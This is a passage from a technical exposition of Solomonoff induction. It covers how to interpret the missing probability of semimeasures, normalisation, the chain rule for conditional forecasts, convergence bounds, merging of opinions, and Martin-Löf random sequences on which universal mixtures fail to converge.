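It seems doubtful that the missing mass of $M$ corresponds to anything like death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it does, and an informal post on the same research, *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, gives two reasons to doubt it. First, under $M$, sequences are especially likely to end after strings that have short descriptions, and most of those strings have nothing to do with anyone's destruction. Second, an agent could expect to be destroyed without expecting its sequence to end, since it might predict that its sensors will report blackness from then on.

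### An evidence gap, or ignorance

Hutter mentions another reading, from Dempster–Shafer theory, in which evidence can support a claim and its negation to degrees that add up to less than 1. On this reading, the evidence in Campbell's example would support a dry day to degree 1/2 and rain to degree 1/6, and the remaining 1/3 would be assigned to neither.

When a program stops printing, it gives no next symbol, and the other programs don't determine how to divide its share of the probability. Wyeth and Hutter therefore treat a semimeasure $\nu$ as representing the set of all probability measures $p$ that give each event at least as much probability as $\nu$ does. After 010, the probability of rain could then be anything from 1/6 to 1/2, depending on how much of the missing third goes to rain.

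To make a decision from a set of measures we need an extra rule. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for a non-negative utility $f$ is

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(f \ge b)\,db.$$

This integral adds up, over all thresholds $b$, the probability that $\nu$ assigns outright to a utility of at least $b$. For these semimeasures, it equals the lowest expected utility under any measure in the set. In the umbrella example, carrying the umbrella is a loss of 0.4 and getting wet is a loss of 1. Let utility be 1 minus loss. Leaving the umbrella at home has utility 1 if it stays dry, to which $\nu$ assigns only 1/2, so the integral is 0.5. Carrying it has utility 0.6 in every case, so the integral is 0.6. The cautious forecaster therefore takes the umbrella, because the chance of rain might be as high as 1/2.

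The ignorance and death readings give the same answers if rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, because the worst that can happen after a program stops is then a reward of 0 for ever, which is what death amounts to. In the environment with the two actions, however, the smallest possible reward is 1. The ignorance reading therefore assigns a higher value than the death reading when a program stops, so always choosing action 2 has value 4/3 and the risky action is the better choice. The ignorance reading also has a technical advantage, since its expected utilities are lower semicomputable under fairly mild conditions on the utility, while under the death reading this can fail as soon as negative rewards are possible.

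The pessimism is poorly supported. Not knowing where the mass goes is no reason to expect the worst, and Wyeth and Hutter concede that imprecise probabilities alone don't justify this. One reader of the informal post replied that an agent can't steer what it doesn't know about, so unknown outcomes will usually be worse than the ones it has arranged, and some pessimism is reasonable. That might hold for an agent, but it doesn't seem to apply to someone who only forecasts the weather and has no influence on it.

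Sterkenburg doubts that the missing mass needs any interpretation, and describes a semimeasure as "primarily a formal necessity". No computable measure dominates all computable measures, and allowing for missing mass makes a dominating element possible. Sterkenburg also finds a tension in the idea that the missing mass is the chance of the world ending. Binary sequences are supposed to be able to encode any prediction problem, so they should also be able to encode the ending, for instance with a special block of digits. And if the true source can stop, it is no longer clear what it would mean for a predictor to converge to it.

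Sterkenburg's view looks right for plain forecasting. The weather record doesn't end, and a forecaster who knows this doesn't need a probability that it will. The choice between readings matters once someone has to assign a value to what happens in the gap, as with the agent's rewards.

### Normalisation

If the sequence certainly continues, the obvious repair is to rescale the values for the next symbol so that they sum to 1:

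$$b_{\text{norm}}(a|x) = \frac{b(xa)}{\sum_{c} b(xc)}.$$

In Campbell's example, this turns 1/2 and 1/6 into 3/4 and 1/4. Solomonoff did this to $M$ at every step, starting from the empty string. It amounts to ignoring the programs that have stopped and keeping the proportions among those that still make predictions.

To see what this does to whole strings, note that rescaling multiplies every forecast at step $t$ by the same factor,

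$$g_t = \frac{b(x_{<t})}{\sum_c b(x_{<t}c)}.$$

The original value of a string is $b(\epsilon)$ times the product of the original forecasts along it, and the normalised value is the product of the rescaled forecasts. The ratio of the normalised value to the original one is therefore

$$d = \frac{g_1\, g_2 \cdots g_n}{b(\epsilon)}.$$

The correction factor $d$ is the product of the factors that make up for the probability lost at each step. For Hay's two coins each step contributes 4/3, so $d = (4/3)^n$, and $b_{\text{norm}}$ is the source that gives 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. The formula would divide by zero if all continuations of a string had value zero. This never happens with $M$, but it does happen after the string 1 on the toy machine with three programs. In such cases Hutter gives every symbol the same value.

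If $b$ is a semimeasure, the continuations of a string never get more than the string itself. Then every factor in $d$ is at least 1, so $d \ge 1$ and

$$b_{\text{norm}}(x) \ge b(x) \ge c\,\nu(x).$$

Normalisation preserves dominance with the same constant. The abstract of *Complexity-based induction systems* (Solomonoff, 1978) credits Levin with the dominance inequality for the unnormalised prior and reports a corresponding result for the normalised one. Normalisation also lowers the total log loss on every sequence by $\log_2 d \ge 0$ bits.

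How large does $d$ get? Suppose that a computable measure $\mu$ generates the data and that $M(x) \ge c\,\mu(x)$. Averaging $d$ over all strings of length $n$ gives

$$\sum_{x} \mu(x)\,\frac{M_{\text{norm}}(x)}{M(x)} \le \frac{1}{c} \sum_x M_{\text{norm}}(x) = \frac1c.$$

If a step loses a share $s$ of the probability, it adds $-\ln(1-s)$, which is at least $s$, to $\ln d$. The shares $M$ loses over all time therefore total at most $\ln(1/c)$ on average. For an environment with $c = 2^{-20}$, that is about 14. A forecaster could lose half the probability on about 28 days, or a tenth on about 140, but couldn't lose a tenth every day forever. On this kind of data, the disagreement over how to interpret the missing probability affects only a limited number of early forecasts.

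For a function that isn't a semimeasure, the factors can be smaller than 1 and their product can shrink towards zero. For example, the function that equals 1 on every string dominates every environment, but each step contributes a factor of 1/2. Normalising this function gives the fair coin, which dominates no deterministic environment.

A less extreme case is the earlier function $b$, which halves $M$'s value on every string ending in 1 and still dominates everything that $M$ does. On fair-coin weather, normalising contributes a factor close to 4/3 after a dry day and close to 2/3 after a wet one, so a dry day and a wet day together multiply $d$ by about 8/9. After 100 days $d$ is roughly 1/360, after 1000 days it is below $10^{-25}$, and it has no positive lower bound. So $b_{\text{norm}}$ is a proper measure, but it no longer dominates the fair coin, and the convergence theorem doesn't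 apply. Hutter warns that the correction factor may also be unbounded for $m$ and $k$, neither of which is a semimeasure. Normalising them doesn't make up for the lack of that property.

Normalising never changes the decision, because the decision depends only on the ratios between the values. In Campbell's example, the raw values give an expected loss of 1/6 for leaving the umbrella at home and 0.4 × 2/3, or about 0.27, for carrying it. The normalised values give 0.25 and 0.4, so leaving it at home is still better. The cautious rule above favoured carrying it because that rule does more than rescale the values. It assigns the whole missing third to rain. Normalising does change the reported probabilities. According to Hutter, it can speed up or slow down their convergence, and there are partly predictable sequences on which only the normalised version of $M$ succeeds.

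There are other ways to turn a semimeasure into a measure besides Solomonoff's formula. Suppose the first symbol from a source is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. If it is 1, the source continues for ever. If it is 0, the source stops there with probability 1/2 and otherwise continues for ever. Solomonoff's formula leaves the first forecast at 1/2, because no probability is missing at that step. If we condition on the sequence never ending, the first symbol is 1 with probability 2/3. Both procedures are reasonable. Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical choice, and Solomonoff's rule is the most common proposal.

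Normalising also has the drawback that no program can approximate $M_{\text{norm}}$ from below. If one could, $M_{\text{norm}}$ would be computable, like every lower semicomputable measure. But $M_{\text{norm}}$ dominates all computable sequences, which no computable measure does. A program can still produce estimates that converge to $M_{\text{norm}}(x)$, but they must be allowed to move down as well as up. Sterkenburg asks why someone who accepts this weaker kind of approximation wouldn't simply average over all the measures that can be approximated this way.

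### The conditional as a ratio

With or without normalisation, the forecasts so far have all been ratios of string values, and the coins from the discussion of dominance show why that is convenient. The mixture of the three coins gave the string 1101 probability 62/1024. For 11011, multiply each coin's contribution to 1101 by its chance of another 1:

$$\xi(11011) = \frac{3\cdot\frac14 + 32\cdot\frac12 + 27\cdot\frac34}{1024} = \frac{37}{1024}, \qquad \xi(1|1101) = \frac{37}{62}.$$

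The forecast for a 0 is 25/62, and the two sum to 1 because all three coins are proper measures.

This ratio gives the same result as Bayesian updating. After 1101, the weights of the coins have moved from 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to 3/62, 32/62 and 27/62. Averaging the coins' chances of a 1 with these new weights gives 37/62 again. Dividing one string probability by the other includes this update automatically, so there is no need to compute the new weights separately.

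The other convenient thing is that the forecasts multiply back together. Along 1101, the mixture gives the symbols that come up probabilities of 1/2, 9/16, 7/18 and 31/56, and the product of these is 31/512, which is 62/1024. In general,

$$b(x_{1:n}) = b(\epsilon)\prod_{t=1}^{n} b(x_t|x_{<t}),$$

because each numerator cancels against the next denominator. This is the chain rule applied $n$ times, and it connects dominance to forecasts. Dominance limits how small $b(x_{1:n})$ can be compared with $\mu(x_{1:n})$. The chain rule turns that into a limit on the combined error of all $n$ forecasts.

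### Giving the machine the past as side input

For complexity measures, the literature often defines the conditional differently. The machine reads the past $x$ on an extra tape, and $Km_{\text{side}}(a|x)$ is the length of the shortest program that then prints $a$. The conditional prediction is $m_{\text{side}}(a|x) = 2^{-Km_{\text{side}}(a|x)}$. This seems natural because $a$ gets a high value if the past makes it easy to produce. One can also approximate $m_{\text{side}}$ from below by running programs and recording ever shorter ones that print $a$.

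But this conditional obeys the chain rule only approximately. The lengths satisfy

$$Km(xa) = Km(x) + Km_{\text{side}}(a|x) \pm O(\log n),$$

where $n$ is the length of $xa$. Hutter notes that the equation fails even if we allow a constant error.

A long run of wet days shows where the logarithm comes from. $Km(1^n)$ stays bounded, but a program that prints $n$ ones and then a 0 must contain $n$, which takes at least about $\log_2 n$ bits for most $n$. For a typical $n$ near a million that is about 20 bits, so the ratio definition gives a dry day after the run a value of about a millionth or less, apart from a constant factor. If the run is on the side tape, the program doesn't need to contain $n$. It only has to print a 0, so its length doesn't depend on the past.

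So the side-input definition gives poor forecasts even in this simplest case. If "print a 0" takes 5 bits, a dry day always gets a value of at least 1/32. Rain can't get more than 1, so after normalising, the chance of a dry day is at least 1/33, or about 3%, however many wet days came before. The forecast therefore never approaches the true probability, which is 0.

In many uses of complexity theory nobody would worry about a logarithmic term. If someone splits a string into two halves and applies the approximate rule once, the error is a few dozen bits at most for any string of practical length. But a sequence predictor applies the rule at every step. Under log loss, an error in a conditional adds bits, and the errors of successive steps can add up:

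| Error at step $t$ (bits) | Possible total after 1000 steps | Possible total after 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| $1/t^2$ | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1000 | 1,000,000 |
| $\log_2 t$ | about 8530 | about 18.5 million |

The convergence proof needs the total excess loss to stay below a constant however long the sequence gets, because only then must the errors of the individual forecasts shrink to zero. If the environment takes 500 bits to describe, the exact chain rule keeps this total to about 500 bits. With an error of $\log_2 t$ at each step, the best guarantee after 1000 steps is about 9000 bits. This guarantee is worthless, since a predictor that assigns probability 1/2 to every symbol loses only 1000 bits. Even an error of one bit per step is too much. The errors may have different signs and largely cancel in a given case, but that has to be proved.

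By contrast, a constant factor in $b(x)$ itself does not harm this bound. If $b$ is a hundred times smaller than $M$ on every string, the factor enters the total loss only once and adds less than 7 bits.

### What the ratio costs

For these reasons Hutter defines the conditional as a ratio for every candidate, including those that come from complexity measures. The ratio can't exceed 1 if $b$ is monotone, but it may for a function like $k$, which can rise when a string gets longer.

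A ratio of two lower semicomputable functions need not be lower semicomputable. Suppose a program's first estimates are 1/4 for $b(x)$ and 1/8 for $b(x1)$, so the estimated forecast for a 1 is 1/2. If the estimate for $b(x)$ rises to 1/2, the forecast drops to 1/4. If the estimate for $b(x1)$ later rises to 3/8, the forecast jumps to 3/4. Both estimates only increased, but the forecast fell and then rose, so the program never had a guaranteed lower bound on it. For $M$ this is unavoidable, because no program can approximate its conditional predictions from below.

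Someone who only wants to act can skip the division. All actions share the denominator $b(x)$, so it is enough to compare the sums

$$\sum_a b(xa)\,\ell(a,y)$$

for the different actions $y$, where $\ell(a,y)$ is the loss from action $y$ when symbol $a$ comes. With non-negative losses, a program can approximate each of these sums from below. But that doesn't settle which sum is smaller. With the umbrella, leaving it at home may look better for a long time, until the estimate for $b(x1)$ rises once more and carrying it becomes the better choice.

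## Proving that the predictions converge

Because $M$ dominates every computable environment $\mu$, its total log loss can exceed that of a forecaster who knows $\mu$ by only a limited amount. Solomonoff's theorem turns this into a limit on the errors of the individual forecasts. For every computable measure $\mu$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_a \big(M(a|x_{<t}) - \mu(a|x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + O(1).$$

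Solomonoff proved that the predictions converge for binary sequences, and Hutter extended the proof to any finite alphabet in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*.

### Dominance limits the total

Take the ratio of the probabilities that $\mu$ and $M$ give to the first $n$ symbols, and average its logarithm over strings drawn from $\mu$:

$$D_n = \mathbf{E}\left[\ln \frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{M(x_{1:n})}\right].$$

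This is the relative entropy between $\mu$ and $M$. It is also $M$'s expected regret against a forecaster who knows $\mu$, measured in nats (one bit is $\ln 2$ nats). Since $M(x) \ge c\,\mu(x)$, the ratio $\mu(x)/M(x)$ never exceeds $1/c$. Here $c$ is about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so $D_n \le \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + O(1)$ for every $n$.

Without dominance, $D_n$ can grow without bound. If the true chance of rain is 3/4 every day and a forecaster always predicts 1/2, each day adds about 0.13 to $D_n$.

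### The chain rule divides the total among the days

By the chain rule, the probability of a string is the product of the conditional probabilities along it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so

$$D_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{E}[d_t], \qquad d_t = \sum_a \mu(a|x_{<t}) \ln \frac{\mu(a|x_{<t})}{M(a|x_{<t})}.$$

Here $d_t$ is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the forecasts for day $t$ alone. This equation can fail for forecasts that aren't ratios of string values, such as those from the side-tape definition, and a bound on $D_n$ then implies nothing about the daily terms.

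### An inequality turns each day's share into squared errors

It remains to show that $d_t$ is at least as large as the day's squared errors. Write $y_a$ for the true probabilities and $z_a$ for the forecasts. The claim is

$$\sum_a (y_a - z_a)^2 \le \sum_a y_a \ln\frac{y_a}{z_a}.$$

Start with two symbols whose forecasts sum to 1. One symbol has true probability $y$ and forecast $z$, and the other has $1-y$ and $1-z$. Both squared errors are $(y-z)^2$, so we need

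$$f(z) = y \ln\frac{y}{z} + (1-y)\ln\frac{1-y}{1-z} - 2(y-z)^2 \ge 0.$$

At $z = y$ the function is zero. Its derivative is

$$f'(z) = (z-y)\left(\frac{1}{z(1-z)} - 4\right),$$

and the second factor is never negative because $z(1-z)$ is at most 1/4. So $f$ doesn't rise while $z$ is below $y$ and doesn't fall once $z$ is above it, which makes zero its lowest value.

For a larger alphabet, Hutter sorts the symbols into two groups, those whose forecasts are too low and the rest, and treats each group as one symbol. Merging symbols never increases relative entropy. Within a group all errors have the same sign, so the sum of their squares is at most the square of their sum. The result then follows from the two-symbol case.

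$M$'s forecasts sum to less than 1, so we add a symbol meaning "no further symbol", whose true probability is 0 and whose forecast is the missing mass. This leaves the relative entropy unchanged and can only increase the sum of squared errors, so the inequality also holds without the extra symbol.

This step needs the semimeasure property. If the forecasts summed to more than 1, the extra symbol would need a negative forecast, and $d_t$ could be negative. For example, let $b$ be the function that halves $M$'s value on every string ending in rain, and suppose a fair coin decides each day's weather. After a dry day, $b$ gives about 1/2 to another dry day and 1/4 to rain, so $d_t$ is about 0.35. After a wet day, it gives about 1 to a dry day and 1/2 to rain, so $d_t$ is about −0.35. The terms cancel on average and the total stays bounded, as dominance requires, but the squared errors still average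 about 0.16 a day for ever.

The proof uses no other property of $M$, so the total expected squared error is at most $\ln(1/c)$ for any semimeasure that dominates $\mu$ with constant $c$ and whose forecasts are ratios. For the mixture of three coins, where the 3/4 coin had weight 1/4, this bound is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The first forecast, 1/2 for each side, contributes 0.125 to the total.

### What the bound allows for a 500-bit environment

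If the shortest program for $\mu$ has 500 bits, the expected sum of squared errors is at most about 347, ignoring the additive constant. By the same $c/\varepsilon^2$ count, the expected number of days on which some forecast is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 34,700, or 95 years. With only two symbols, the bound for the rain forecast alone is half as large, because both symbols contribute to the sum.

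An unlucky run can have many more bad days than the average, so the average alone only shows that the number stays below about 3.5 million with probability 99%. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) bounds another measure of error, the Hellinger distance, which adds up the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. Its expected total over all time is also at most $\ln(1/c)$. Hutter reports that the total exceeds this bound by more than $s$ with probability at most $e^{-s/2}$. For the 500-bit environment, the total therefore stays below 357 with probability above 99%. A forecast that is off by 0.1 adds at least 0.0025 to the total, so with the same probability there are at most about 143,000 bad days.

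These results don't tell us at which steps the large errors occur. Li and Vitányi state in their textbook that the expected squared error at step $t$ shrinks faster than $1/t$, but Hutter points out that this doesn't follow from the errors having a finite sum. Suppose the error is $1/\sqrt{t}$ when $t$ is a cube and zero otherwise. The errors sum to about 2.6, yet at step 1000 the error is 0.032, which is 32 times $1/t$.

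$M$ does behave somewhat like this. After $n$ wet days in a row, it gives a dry day a value of $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor. For most $n$ this is below about $1/n$, but it jumps up when $n$ has a short description. So $M$ gives a change a higher value on day $2^{20}$ than on a typical day with a similar number. Hutter finds this odd but not absurd, since people worried about 1 January 2000 for a similar reason. The values have a finite sum, so the jumps can't be too large or too frequent.

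The bound can also be far too pessimistic about the future. Suppose every observation is the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The theorem allows a total error of almost 700,000, but most of that concerns the first picture. Hutter gives a bound on the errors still to come after $n$ observations, which is $\ln 2$ times

$$K(\mu|x_{1:n}) + K(n)$$

plus a constant, where $K(\mu|x_{1:n})$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$ that can read the record. After one picture this is a small number. The total bound can't be improved much in general, however, since a counting argument shows that for most environments a number of errors proportional to $K(\mu)$ is unavoidable.

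### The deterministic case

If the environment produces one fixed sequence $\omega$, the proof takes a single line. For any $p$ between 0 and 1, $1-p \le -\ln p$. Applying this to each forecast and then using the chain rule gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(1 - M(\omega_t|\omega_{<t})\big) \le -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln M(\omega_t|\omega_{<t}) = -\ln M(\omega_{1:n}) = \ln 2 \cdot KM(\omega_{1:n}).$$

If a 500-bit program prints the sequence, $KM$ never exceeds 500, so the sum of the errors stays below 347. Because these errors are not squared, at most about 3,470 forecasts can give the actual symbol a probability below 0.9, compared with 34,700 under the general bound. At most 500 can give it a probability below 1/2, because each of these adds more than one bit of log loss. These limits hold for the individual sequence, without averaging over sequences.

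The sum covers only the symbols that occur. For a semimeasure, additivity gives the same bound for the other symbols, because their forecasts at step $t$ add up to at most $1 - M(\omega_t|\omega_{<t})$. Without additivity, the bound can fail for these symbols, as it does for the function that equals 1 on every string.

On deterministic sequences, closeness to $M$ can make up for a lack of additivity. Hutter proves that if $a\,M(x) \le b(x) \le c\,M(x)$ for all $x$, the values $b$ gives to wrong symbols sum to at most $c/a$ times $\ln 2 \cdot KM$. The function that halves $M$ after rain has $c/a = 2$, so its values for wrong symbols go to zero on every computable sequence. But its values for the right symbols needn't converge. When dry and wet days alternate, they approach 1/2 before a wet day and 2 before a dry day. Normalising makes them converge to 1, because the wrong symbol's share goes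 to zero, though it didn't help with the fair coin.

### Modes of convergence

Solomonoff's theorem establishes convergence in mean sum, meaning that the expected sum of the squared errors is finite. This implies convergence with probability 1, because the sum itself is then finite with probability 1, so its terms must go to zero.

Convergence with probability 1 does not imply that the squared errors have a finite sum. An error of $1/\ln t$ on day $t$ goes to zero on every sequence, but its squares have an infinite sum. The error also stays above 0.01 until about day $10^{43}$, so a forecaster with such errors is no use to anyone who wants accuracy of 1%.

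Convergence in the mean is weaker than convergence in mean sum, because it requires only that the expected squared error on day $t$ goes to zero as $t$ grows. For example, a forecaster might be perfect except on one randomly chosen day in each of the stretches 1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–15 and so on. This forecaster converges in the mean, since the chance of failure on day $t$ goes to zero, but still fails infinitely often.

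The ratio of forecast to true probability also goes to 1, with probability 1, for the symbols that actually occur. For other symbols, it can go to infinity even while the difference vanishes. In an example from Hutter, the true chance of rain on day $t$ is $\tfrac12 t^{-3}$, and the forecaster mixes this environment with one where the chance is $\tfrac12 t^{-2}$. With positive probability it never rains, and a dry record never rules out the second environment. If the two start with equal weights, then after 1000 dry days the forecast chance of rain is about 440 times too high, although the absolute error is only about 0.0000002. An error this small could still matter to an insurer of very rare and very large losses.

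### Why "rapid" means linear in K

The theorem's bound grows in proportion to $K(\mu)$, and it helps to compare this with a bound that grows like $2^{K(\mu)}$.

| $K(\mu)$ in bits | $\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$ | $2^{K(\mu)}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | about 1,000 |
| 30 | 21 | about $10^9$ |
| 100 | 69 | about $10^{30}$ |
| 500 | 347 | about $10^{150}$ |

Environments of practical interest may well take hundreds of bits to describe. A bound in the last column would then be far too large for convergence to count as rapid, though the forecasts would still converge in mean sum.

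The exponential column applies to a predictor that Li and Teng (2026) study in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, which only approximates a universal mixture. Its expected log loss on sequences drawn from the mixture is at most $\eta$ bits above the mixture's own. They prove that its total squared error in an environment $\mu$ is finite but can be of the order of $K(\mu) + \eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$, and that this worst case occurs for infinitely many environments.

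Suppose a mixture gives a small probability $q$ to some beginning of a deterministic environment's sequence, and we replace the next $N$ forecasts along that sequence with 1/2 for each symbol. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, and the beginning has probability $q$ under the mixture, so the expected extra loss is at most $qN$. But in the environment itself the beginning is certain to occur, and each replaced forecast adds 1/2 to the squared error. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $q = 2^{-30}$, we can replace over ten million forecasts and add more than five million to the total squared error. Being close to a universal mixture on average is therefore a much weaker guarantee than dominance, which limits the extra loss on every string, including those to which the mixture gives very low probability.

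### Predictions many steps ahead

The theorem covers only predictions of the next symbol. Good forecasts for tomorrow don't guarantee good answers to questions about longer periods, such as whether it will rain at all this summer or whether the rain will ever stop.

Laplace's rule of succession shows the gap. It starts from a uniform prior over the chance of rain, and after $n$ wet days in a row it gives rain tomorrow a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$. If it rains every day, this goes to 1, and the squared errors have a finite sum. But the probability of $k$ further wet days is $(n+1)/(n+k+1)$. After 1000 wet days, rain tomorrow has probability 0.999, another 1000 wet days have probability 0.50, and rain for ever has probability 0, however long the record is. Hutter shows that putting half of the prior on "it always rains" solves this problem. The probability of rain for ever is then 0.999 after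 1000 wet days.

Only the second prior dominates the environment in which it always rains. Laplace's rule gives $n$ wet days a probability of $1/(n+1)$, which goes to zero, so no positive constant satisfies the dominance condition. Its one-step forecasts are still good, so dominance is sufficient for such forecasts but not necessary. Good forecasts far ahead require more than good one-step forecasts do.

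In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about such predictions. It requires the predictor to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under $\mu$. This condition is called absolute continuity, and dominance implies it. The theorem states that, with $\mu$-probability 1, the largest difference between the predictor's and $\mu$'s conditional probabilities of any future event goes to zero. The events may concern the entire infinite future. For example, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies the theorem to the hypothesis "all ravens are black". Since the theorem is about measures, we apply it to the normalised version of $M$, which dominates everything that $M$ dominates.

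The idea of the proof is fairly simple. For a record $x$ and a continuation $y$ of any length,

$$\frac{M_{\text{norm}}(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)} = \frac{M_{\text{norm}}(xy)/\mu(xy)}{M_{\text{norm}}(x)/\mu(x)}.$$

According to *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009), the ratio of the two string probabilities converges to a positive limit with $\mu$-probability 1 exactly when absolute continuity holds. Once it has nearly converged, the numerator and denominator on the right are almost equal for typical continuations $y$ of any length. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that absolute continuity is also essentially necessary for this kind of agreement.

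Sterkenburg derives the convergence of mixtures directly from this theorem. This proof is shorter than Solomonoff's, but it gives no figure comparable to the 347 because the theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence.

Blackwell and Dubins's result is known as merging of opinions because $\mu$ can also stand for another person's beliefs. Someone who is sure that it will always rain is then also sure that a user of $M$ will come to agree. The user of $M$ is not sure of this, since $M$ gives positive probability to a dry day, which would prove the other person wrong. Both expect agreement if absolute continuity holds in both directions, as QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) notes that on this reading the theorem is only about a Bayesian's beliefs. It does not establish whether the two people will actually come to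 agree.

### If μ lies outside the class

The proof needs $M$ to dominate the true environment $\mu$. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that, as far as he knew, nature is not subject to the computability restrictions that statisticians face. If $M$ does not dominate $\mu$, how much of the convergence result still holds depends on how far $\mu$ is from the environments that $M$ does dominate.

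In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter considers two easy cases for mixtures. If $\mu$ is an average of finitely many environments in the class, the mixture still dominates it, with a constant at least as large as the smallest weight the mixture gives those environments. If $\mu$ isn't in the class but the total relative entropy between it and some member never exceeds $s$, the bound for that member also holds for $\mu$ with $s$ added.

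A harder case is a coin whose chance of heads no program can compute. Laplace's rule is computable and learns any such chance, with a total relative entropy of about $\tfrac12 \ln n$ after $n$ tosses. $M$ dominates the measure behind Laplace's rule, so Hutter concludes that $M$'s total is larger by at most a constant, which makes it at most about 7 plus a constant after a million tosses. The total may grow without limit, but the average error per toss goes to zero. The same argument works whenever some computable predictor has an average relative entropy that goes to zero.

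If no computable predictor does well on a sequence, $M$ can fail too. The earlier construction always continues the sequence with a symbol to which the predictor gives probability at most 1/2. Applied to $M$, it yields an uncomputable sequence on which $M$'s squared error on the actual symbol is at least 1/4 at every step.

Sterkenburg therefore distinguishes reliability, or convergence to the true probabilities, from optimality, or doing about as well as any rival in a given pool. Reliability requires an assumption about nature, while optimality requires only one about which rivals matter. The regret bound gives a form of optimality on every sequence, computable or not. However, Sterkenburg points out that a mixture need not converge to the right symbols on every sequence where some predictor in its pool does. Without an assumption about $\mu$, the guarantee therefore covers total log loss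 but not the individual forecasts.

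## Checking convergence on single sequences and on partly predictable ones

Solomonoff's theorem guarantees convergence with probability 1 when a computable measure generates the whole sequence. Under a fair coin, however, each infinite sequence has probability 0, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence on any particular one. And if only some symbols follow a computable rule, there may be no computable measure for the theorem to apply to.

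### Random sequences, one at a time

A sequence of coin tosses can look suspicious in many ways, such as having too few heads. In 1966, Per Martin-Löf proposed calling a sequence random if it passes every test for such irregularities that a program can carry out. Levin showed that a sequence $\omega$ is Martin-Löf random with respect to $\mu$ exactly when the ratio $M(\omega_{1:n})/\mu(\omega_{1:n})$ stays below some constant, which is the condition from the comparison of $m$ with $M$.

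We can read this ratio as the fortune of a gambler who starts with at most one unit, bets according to $M$'s forecasts, and gets odds that are fair under $\mu$. If a supposedly fair coin keeps landing 0, the fortune grows without limit, so the run of zeros isn't random. The randomness deficiency of a sequence is the base-2 logarithm of the largest fortune the gambler reaches while betting on it. At fair odds, the gambler has at most a 1/1000 chance of multiplying the starting money by 1000, so deficiencies above 10 bits are rare.

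Dominance also keeps the ratio above some positive constant. These two bounds alone don't show that $M$'s forecasts approach $\mu$'s on every random sequence, because the ratio could keep moving up and down between them. The textbook by Li and Vitányi stated convergence on all random sequences as a theorem, but the proof turned out to have a gap. Hutter (2003), in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability*, asked whether the statement is true.

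### A universal prior that fails

A universal semimeasure's forecasts don't always converge to the true probabilities on an individual random sequence. In *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, Hutter and Muchnik (2007) constructed a universal semimeasure and a Martin-Löf random sequence $\alpha$ on which its forecasts do not converge to those of the fair coin.

The sequence $\alpha$ is built from $M$ one bit at a time. The $n$th bit is 0 if appending a 0 gives a string with $M$-value at most $2^{-n}$, and 1 otherwise. When appending a 0 gives a value above $2^{-n}$, appending a 1 must give a value below it, because the two values sum to at most the value of the previous string, which is at most $2^{-(n-1)}$. So $M(\alpha_{1:n}) \le 2^{-n}$ for every $n$, and the gambler never makes a profit on $\alpha$. No program can compute $\alpha$, but a program can guess it using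 estimates of $M$. As these estimates rise, the guesses only move later in alphabetical order.

Let $\nu$ be the fair coin restricted to the sequences that come before $\alpha$ in that order. A program can approximate $\nu$ from below because its guesses at $\alpha$ only move later, so it only ever adds sequences. Suppose $\alpha$ begins with 101. Among strings of length three, 000, 001, 010, 011 and 100 come before 101 and get 1/8 each, and the others get 0. After a first 1, $\nu$ therefore predicts a 0 with probability 1, although the coin is fair. $\nu$ is equally certain before every 0 in $\alpha$, since switching that 0 to a 1 would give a sequence that comes after $\alpha$.

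By itself $\nu$ isn't universal, but the mixture $M' = \tfrac89\nu + \tfrac19 M$ is. Let $x$ be a beginning of $\alpha$ with $n-1$ symbols, and suppose that $\alpha$ continues with 01. Then $\nu(x) = \nu(x0)$, and $\nu(x0) \ge 2^{-(n+1)}$ because everything that begins with $x00$ comes before $\alpha$. Since $M(x) \le 2^{-(n-1)}$ is at most four times that,

$$M'(0|x) \ge \frac{\tfrac89\,\nu(x0)}{\tfrac89\,\nu(x0) + \tfrac49\,\nu(x0)} = \frac23.$$

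In a random sequence of fair coin tosses, 01 occurs at a quarter of all positions. So $M'$ forever assigns a probability of at least 2/3 at a quarter of all steps, where the true probability is 1/2.

Hutter and Muchnik have a second proof that avoids a possible objection to the first, that a predictor with eight ninths of its weight on a strange component should be expected to fail. They add to $M$ only a small multiple of a function whose ratio to the fair coin keeps switching between 1 and 1/2 along $\alpha$. If $M$'s own ratio to the fair coin converges, the ratio for the sum can't, so at least one of the two predictors fails, though the proof doesn't show which.

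### Every universal mixture has such a sequence

Some universal mixture might still have converged on every random sequence, which would have been a good reason to prefer it to the others. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff’s Mixture*, ruled this out.

Their first proof concerns both possible next symbols together. Take any universal mixture $M$ and build $\alpha$ from it as before. Then take the function that agrees with $M$ on strings that never have a 1 where the rule for $\alpha$ demands a 0, and that is zero on all other strings. It is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it is one of the mixture's own components, with some weight $w$. Along $\alpha$ it has the same values as $M$, so its share of the mixture stays at $w$ for ever. But before every 0 of $\alpha$ it gives no probability to a 1. The forecasts of the whole mixture then satisfy

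$$M(0|x) + M(1|x) \le 1 - w\,M(1|x).$$

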